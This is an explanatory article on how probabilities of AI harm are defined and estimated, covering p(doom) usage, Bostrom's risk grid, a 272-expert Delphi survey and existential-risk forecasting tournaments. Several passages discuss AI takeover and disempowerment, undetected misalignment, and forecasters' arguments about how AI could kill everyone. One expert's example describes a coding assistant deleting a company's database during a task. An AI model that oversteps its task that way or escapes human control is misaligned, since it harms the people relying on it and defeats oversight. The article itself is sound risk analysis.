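# How likely each level of AI harm is, from disruption to human extinction, and why estimates differ

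## Levels of harm and how they nest

Artificial intelligence could cause harm ranging from lasting economic and political damage to the death of everyone alive. Researchers, forecasters and company leaders who worry about the worst of these outcomes often express their worry as a probability, informally called p(doom), where "doom" means whatever disaster the speaker has in mind.

Estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI don't all refer to the same outcome. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). The article listed several well-known estimates: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.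 Amodei's figure was for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. Academic usage can be narrower. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al., 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

Two people can therefore give the same probability of doom while expecting very different outcomes. Nathan Barnard, in *Taboo P(doom)*, imagines one person who expects machines to strip humans for their atoms and another who expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies. In the second case, people might even live very good lives, but humanity would miss out on almost all the value the future could have held. Barnard adds that preventing the two outcomes would plausibly take different measures.

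### Five levels of harm

The mildest level that matters here is substantial worsening, in which AI leaves the world much worse off but humanity survives. A long global depression or an entrenched surveillance state would qualify.

The next level is mass death, which researchers usually call a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, finds no single precise definition of global catastrophic risk and widely differing thresholds. Bostrom and Ćirković, in a 2008 book quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, counted 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as enough and 10,000 deaths as too few, but left the range in between vague. Other researchers start at a billion deaths, a hundred times the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković counted as enough. The forecasting studies use a related threshold, the death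 of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period.

In disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. This can happen suddenly, through a takeover by AI systems that do not share human aims and gain effectively all power, or gradually, as people hand over one decision after another. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a takeover that spares human lives still disempowers humans. According to *Levels of Doom*, some people hear "disempowerment" as a polite word for extinction, while others imagine a perfectly good place to live, since many people already feel both powerless and fine. An exchange in *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* is about whether slight but permanent disempowerment should count as doom.

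Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all where a study sets a cut-off such as 5,000 survivors. It can have any cause, including starvation, pollution or falling birth rates. Violent extinction is extinction in which someone or something deliberately kills people. Which cases count as violent depends on how one defines intent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which machines find solar panels more profitable than farmland and most of the remaining humans starve. The paper classes this as unintentional. It classes a war that kills almost everyone as intentional, even if each side meant to kill only its enemies. Fewer cases would count as violent under a stricter test that required a plan to exterminate the whole species.

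These levels have no strict order, because people can be disempowered without anyone dying, and mass death can leave the survivors in control of their world. *Venn diagrams* gives the example of a "desired dystopia", a permanently impoverished future that most people living in it favour and nobody recognises as a catastrophe. Deciding whether that is worse than a pandemic that kills a billion people takes a moral judgement as well as a forecast.

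### Where graded scales come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from a grid devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable, meaning that people can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that the victims die or suffer irreversible damage to the kind of life they hoped for. Combining scope and intensity gives six categories. For example, a life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, a genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and endurable.

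Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for risks of harm that is both global and terminal. Such an outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

Yet the category is also broad. It includes sudden extinction, which Bostrom called a "bang"; "crunches", in which human life goes on but can never develop into something greater; "shrieks", in which a technologically advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible; and "whimpers", in which such a civilisation gradually loses what people value. Badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, is fourth in the list of bangs, which Bostrom ranked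 loosely by likelihood. It comes after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. One commenter on Barnard's post traces the present confusion to this concept because it grouped extinction with the loss of most of humanity's cosmic prospects.

In 2013 Bostrom added finer divisions to the grid, including harms that reach across generations and a new mildest grade of severity, "imperceptible". He now defined an existential risk as one with crushing effects on all, or almost all, future generations.

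In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord keeps the idea but defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes between a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world where civilisation survives but is permanently trapped in a terrible form. A new dark age does not count if it ends. According to the reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse counts only if it is both global and irreversible. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would therefore not count if humanity fully recovered. A dictatorship that lasted forever could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

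"Potential" is hard to define, though. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys rival definitions. They differ over whether to judge an event by what actually follows or by what could be expected beforehand, and over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. Answers to a survey question about existential catastrophe therefore depend on respondents' values as well as their forecasts, whereas answers about extinction depend much less on values.

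Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger made a similar complaint in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2018) and built a scale around extinction instead. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. They gave each hazard one of six colours, based mainly on its probability of causing human extinction in the next 100 years.

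| Colour | Probability of extinction in 100 years | Typical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Imminent | The brink of a world war |

The bands are deliberately wide because Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that anyone could estimate such risks to better than an order of magnitude or two. They also argued that an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. They extended the scale to smaller disasters (a billion deaths, the collapse of civilisation) and to larger ones (the end of all life on Earth, the end of every civilisation in the visible universe). They included smaller disasters partly because these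 can set off larger ones. Based on their own judgement, they suggested at least a 1% chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, and a 10% chance that a collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe.

The scale works well enough for comparing AI with asteroids, but it is much less useful for comparing people's views of AI, because Musk's 20% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% are both rated red. The colour also combines the likelihood of a harm with its size, so someone told only "red" can't work out either one. For example, the extended version puts AI that does not share human aims in the row for a 1–10% probability, under the heading for the destruction of all life on Earth.

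### Nested and exclusive levels

Asking for a separate probability at each level avoids that problem, provided everyone knows how the levels fit together. Some levels nest, meaning the broader outcome includes the worse one. Every violent extinction is an extinction, and every premature extinction is an existential catastrophe. Other scales use exclusive levels, so each possible future belongs to exactly one level.

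Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI leads to a very bad outcome, a 50% chance that such an outcome would be extinction, and a 25% chance that the extinction would be violent. Their nested estimates are then 40% for a very bad outcome, 20% for extinction and 5% for violent extinction.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Nested: this or anything worse | Exclusive: this alone |
|---|---|---|
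| No very bad outcome | 100% | 60% |
| Very bad, but humanity survives | 40% | 20% |
| Extinction without deliberate killing | 20% | 15% |
| Violent extinction | 5% | 5% |

Only the exclusive column must add up to 100%, because it counts every possible future once. Adding the nested figures of 40%, 20% and 5% gives a meaningless 65%, because it counts violent extinction three times. An inner level can never be more probable than the level around it, so someone who gives 10% to existential catastrophe and 15% to extinction has made a mistake.

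The person in the example could honestly report a p(doom) of 40%, 20% or 5%, depending on what the listener means by doom. The highest figure is eight times the lowest, even though all three reflect the same beliefs about AI.

Overlapping categories can be made exclusive by a rule for assigning cases that fit more than one. Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals, or AI itself. A single event might involve both a murderous state and a murderous AI system, so they place each scenario in the first category on the list that fits it. The order affects each category's total. AI comes last, so its category includes only killings that no human group or individual intended. If AI came first, its share could grow even if everyone's expectations stayed the same.

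### Time limits and conditions

A probability also needs a horizon, the date or period it covers. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that people use the term for the chance that AI kills us within 5–10 years and also within 80–200 years. These chances can differ greatly. A constant risk of 1% a year (another invented figure) would add up to about 10% over ten years and about 53% over seventy-five. People may also expect the risk to change over time. Someone who thinks that today's language models will never reach human-level generality, but that whatever does reach it will be hard to control, could give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

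King also separates plain probabilities from conditional ones. A conditional probability is the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of extinction given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 20% chance if it does, their probability of extinction through AGI this century is 10%.

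For a takeover the full sum has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction given no takeover)

In an example with invented numbers, takeover has a 30% chance, and extinction has a 50% chance if takeover happens and a 2% chance if it does not. The total chance of extinction is then 15% plus 1.4%, or 16.4%. Leaving out the 1.4% would ignore every route to extinction without a takeover, such as a war between states using AI weapons.

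Estimates of harm depend on how much people are assumed to do to prevent it, and this assumption is sometimes left unstated. Turchin and Denkenberger calculated the probabilities in their extended scale as if nobody did anything to prevent the disaster. A commenter on King's post complains that most p(doom) figures don't specify the response they assume, although the risk might be far lower under effective global regulation than if governments do nothing. A person who expects a strong response may give a low number and still think the technology is extremely dangerous.

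### Averages across a group

Surveys usually summarize their answers with a mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) or a median (the middle answer when they are put in order). Suppose seven people give 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 20% because the two highest answers pull it up. Estimates of AI risk are often skewed in this way. Most answers are low, but none can be below 0%, so they can't offset a few very high ones. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent's view, while the mean also reflects the high estimates of a very worried minority.

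The multiplication in the 40%, 20% and 5% example works for one person's consistent beliefs but can fail for a group's medians. Suppose three people put the probability of a very bad outcome at 10%, 40% and 80%, and the probability of extinction given such an outcome at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 40% and 50%, which multiply to 20%. But the three people's own probabilities of extinction are 9%, 20% and 8%, with a median of 9%. For the same reason, the median answers for a set of exclusive outcomes can add up to more or less than 100% even when each respondent's answers add up to exactly 100%.

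## A five-level severity scale rated by 272 experts

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts how much harm AI would cause by 2030. For each risk, such as fraud, cyberattacks or misaligned AI, the experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below human extinction, so a high probability of catastrophe in this study doesn't necessarily mean a high probability of extinction.

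### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings or change their minds without pressure to agree with the most senior person. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. Among those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI.

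The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, every expert divided 100 points among the five mutually exclusive levels according to how likely each was over the next five years. Experts did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks.

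The researchers then averaged the experts' probabilities. They also gave each risk a mean severity score by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by the research group behind the study, works through a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from negligible up to catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

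Very different risks can get the same score. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is more useful than the score for anyone worried about the worst outcomes.

### What each level means

Each level has a description, or anchor, for each of ten kinds of harm. The researchers adapted the anchors from a harm framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and from severity scales by Simon Mylius, a co-author of the study. Six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud, and the researchers adjusted some thresholds in response. The table gives the anchors for deaths, money and two of the intangible harms.

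| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
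| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Over 1 million people affected, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

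"Substantial" harm on this scale is much milder than a substantial worsening of the world, since a single death is enough.

The published anchors leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. A $50 billion loss is too large to be severe and too small to be catastrophic, and one expert asked which level to choose for such a loss. Catastrophe originally started at $10 billion, but people testing the survey thought this was too low, and estimates of some existing damage, such as the cost of cybercrime, were already higher. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level where it was. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but say a sixth level would have made the survey more demanding without making it much more precise. Extending the severe level to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level. Experts who expected a loss in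 the gap had to round it up or down, and any who rounded up would have raised the estimated probability of catastrophe.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest mean severity, which ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49:

| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
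|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-replication that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

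Misalignment, the category closest to AI takeover, had a 9% probability of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations and about 17% under business as usual. The business-as-usual figure is higher than the one for false information, which is in the top five only because the ranking uses mean severity.

Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Risks that started high fell the most, perhaps because experts thought they were easier to reduce, or because work on them had already begun. High figures also have further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations.

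The count of 18 depends heavily on the 10% threshold. The confidence interval for false information extends below 10%, and the researchers acknowledge that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the threshold. They chose 10% as a reference point for comparing risks and do not treat the averages as measured frequencies.

The averages are also easy to misread. MIT's *Delphi findings*, an online dashboard for the study, labels its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but experts didn't have to choose a single level. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is a mean probability, so a very worried minority could have raised it.

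### Agreement in the middle and disagreement about catastrophe

Most experts' answers implied an expected severity around "substantial", but they disagreed much more about how likely catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to a lack of precedents. Experts estimating harm from cybercrime can start from past losses, but there is no comparable record for misalignment, dangerous capabilities or extreme concentrations of power.

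The agreement in the middle of the scale is less reassuring than it sounds, because the anchors set a low threshold for substantial harm. Several experts wrote that AI had already caused it. One gave no points to minor harm from competitive dynamics, reasoning that suicides linked to chatbots ruled out any level without deaths. People can agree that AI will cause at least a few deaths or a few million dollars of damage and still disagree completely about whether it could kill millions.

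The comments on misalignment show that the experts split partly because they disagreed about how powerful AI would become and what counts as misalignment. One expert expected AI systems in 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, thought that misalignment in such systems could easily go unnoticed, and considered catastrophe quite likely without new safeguards. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a target such as profit or user engagement, and so predicted many smaller failures. Others doubted that AI had goals of its own. In reply, one expert argued that an AI coding assistant that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task is already pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want.

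The experts still disagreed about this after three rounds of discussion. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method can reveal such disagreements without resolving them, and they suggest more structured work between people on opposing sides. They set no formal test of consensus for the severity ratings because they wanted to preserve each expert's uncertainty.

The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, everyone rated their own specialities, and the researchers did not select members for their forecasting record. The paper acknowledges these limits. It also notes that forecasting tournaments produced far lower estimates, at 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but these were for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people, not 1 million.

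### Unequal harms at the same level

The anchors at a given level are not equally severe across kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Lower down, the scale oddly treats election interference as minor, alongside a loss of $10,000, while one death counts as substantial.

Financial losses can reach the catastrophic level particularly easily. The substantial level starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, while the catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of annual world economic output.

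The anchors also don't require a single disaster. One expert wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently spreading the $100 billion over the five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries each lost a year's work, that would be catastrophic on this scale, even if people were generally flourishing. An expert who reasoned this way could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting mass death.

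News coverage can easily lose this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five risk, described in terms of weapons and millions of deaths, and gives the full definition later. Some experts surely did have mass death in mind when they rated weapons and cyberattacks, but the published percentages don't separate deaths from financial damage. Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. His argument is strong if the experts meant a million deaths, but weaker if they meant the accumulated cost of fraud.

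The top level also has no upper limit, so an expert who expects a pandemic with 2 million deaths and one who expects human extinction would both put their points there. Readers therefore can't calculate a probability of extinction from the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities or the 17% for misalignment.

It is also hard to decide how much harm to attribute to AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and people might associate it with them simply because it is now involved in so much of life. Members of the panel had a similar worry, and one asked whether to count all the harm done by a flawed AI system or only the harm beyond what would happen without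 AI. The two readings can give very different answers for cybercrime or environmental damage, which would be large problems even without AI.

Saeri and colleagues reply that any scale covering so many harms requires difficult judgements, that they used the best one they could find, and that agreeing on better anchors would take a separate Delphi study. This is a reasonable defence of using the scale as a rough way to set priorities, but it gives much less support for reading 21.5% as the probability of a particular kind of disaster.

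### Different ideas of "pragmatic" policy

The experts also had to decide what pragmatic mitigations would involve, and their comments describe different policies. One person rating dangerous capabilities imagined controls on computing power and mandatory safety tests before release. Another, rating misalignment, attributed much of the reduction in risk to slower AI progress. A third, rating power centralization, assumed that the measures would address safety and leave competition between companies largely alone. Another objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers do not cut safety to save money.

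Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these differences add noise to the comparison between the two scenarios. They kept the description short because a detailed package would have relied on assumptions about future policy that experts might reject, and few experts could have interpreted a budget expressed as a share of national income. The people who tested the survey understood the phrase as intended, to mean realistic measures in the near future. Still, the fall from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics combines each expert's view of the danger with a guess about what governments and companies would do, so it does not estimate what any particular law would achieve.

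### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

Eighteen risks of at least 10% each add up to at least 180%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. As with nested levels, the sum counts some futures more than once. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues say in their supplement that the categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, but accept in the main text that these two overlap.

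Some categories also cause others. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, another of the study's authors, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Experts differed on whether to count the resulting harms in a category's rating. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because other categories already covered the harms that follow from it.

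The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how closely the risks are connected, which the researchers did not ask about. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but 10% if they always occurred together. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers advise against combining the figures into an overall probability, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect each other.

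## Forecasting tournaments that separate mass death from extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict events, asks about mass death and human extinction separately. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts spent months arguing about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel that uses the same threshold for mass death and a far lower one for smaller disasters.

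### How the 2022 tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI questions, reverses the two numbers, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80. The superforecasters had earned that label in earlier contests on short-run questions, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts came from several fields, and the AI experts' medians are based on about 30 people.

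The institute recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the biological-risk experts as typical of their field. The same caution applies to the AI experts, because worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of all the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A broader sample of AI researchers might have given lower estimates.

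In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the study's lead author, said his team spent about six months on definitions. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The team defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

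Extinction by 2100 would have to include a catastrophe. If no more than 10% of the people alive at the start of each five-year period were killed during it, over a billion people would still be alive in 2100. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe therefore gives the probability of extinction if a catastrophe occurs.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth and last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. By the end, participants had written more than five million words of explanation.

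Accuracy on such questions is hard to reward because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had also argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest guesses earned the highest scores. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the money rewarded these guesses, persuasive arguments and forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic. This weakens the suspicion that participants gave low numbers because they couldn't collect a prize for predicting extinction. However, reciprocal scoring rewards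 knowledge of other forecasters, which may not come with knowledge of the future.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The table gives the median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament. The last two rows show the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast, which gives the share of AI catastrophes that each group expected to end in extinction.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
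|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Share ending in extinction, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Share ending in extinction, AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The shares are ratios of group medians, so they may not match what a typical participant would have said, but they help locate the disagreement. The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from the probability of catastrophe, which the experts put 5.6 times as high. The shares differ by a factor of only 1.4. So the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether such a disaster would go on to kill everyone.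 For 2050 they disagreed about both, as their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly 7 and their shares by a factor of more than 5.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). By their figures, fewer than one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes.

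Some other forecasts imply that a much higher share of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Hadshar lists a survey by Sandberg and Bostrom in which the figure was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for AI causing extinction, which implies a share of 100%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 3.99% for a catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction, a share of nearly half. The questions were worded differently, but a range of 18% to 100% still suggests wide disagreement about whether a catastrophe that killed a billion people would lead to extinction.

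In the teams' notes, doubters wrote that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down the millions who live in remote places. Worried participants replied with possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains. They added that people might die as a side effect, for example if an AI system used up resources that humans need or cooled the planet to suit its machines, and that an attempt to kill everyone might need to succeed only once.

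The groups also disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive in time to cause these harms. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. The institute also asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction if AGI had arrived by 2070.

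| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the first row differ slightly from the main results because fewer people answered the later survey. Assuming AGI by 2070 narrows the gap for 2100 from about ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of it. Extending the horizon by a century narrows the gap further, to little more than twofold. Many superforecasters apparently thought the danger was real but further away.

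Even the forecasts of when AI would arrive depended heavily on wording. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. The tournament defined "advanced AI" by a list of capabilities and did not require it to replace human labour.

Superforecasters took AI risk seriously despite giving it low probabilities. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on these risks yet. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as neglected relative to its danger, which is sensible even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

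### Disagreement within the groups

Individual forecasts differed enormously. Before any discussion, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030, more than 200,000 times the group's final median of 0.0001%. Others gave exactly zero. Vasco Grilo, whose question prompted the institute to release the 21.9% figure, objected to the zeros, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive. The AI experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 also varied widely, from about one in a thousand to near certainty, excluding two very low answers.

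Some of this spread may come from the difficulty of expressing tiny probabilities. Avital Morris, writing with the institute on lessons from the tournament, notes that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then overestimate its probability. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the researchers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events. Superforecasters and AI experts are more used to probabilities and probably less suggestible, but the researchers did not run the same comparison on them. A difference between 0.0001% and 0.01% in this tournament could therefore reflect how people handle small numbers as much as what they believe about AI.

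Other skilled forecasters have given much higher numbers. A commenter on the *Summary of posts* contrasts the tournament with Samotsvety, a group whose 13 forecasters put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The two questions differ because a takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity. The institute replied that the definitions made the forecasts hard to compare, but that the gap still suggested a large disagreement. It guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology.

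Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The institute later tried again with a smaller debate between sceptics and worried experts, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

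Reciprocal scoring gives some support to the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the corresponding AI experts it was 0.24%, though there were only five of them. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Someone can do well on this measure by knowing the community's opinions, even if those opinions are wrong.

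### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The clearest finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk ...* is that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI's actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

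| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

It is not very surprising when one event with a 10% chance happens. Four such outcomes in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they are not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved.

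The experts did not do better overall, because the questions also covered other subjects. For example, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

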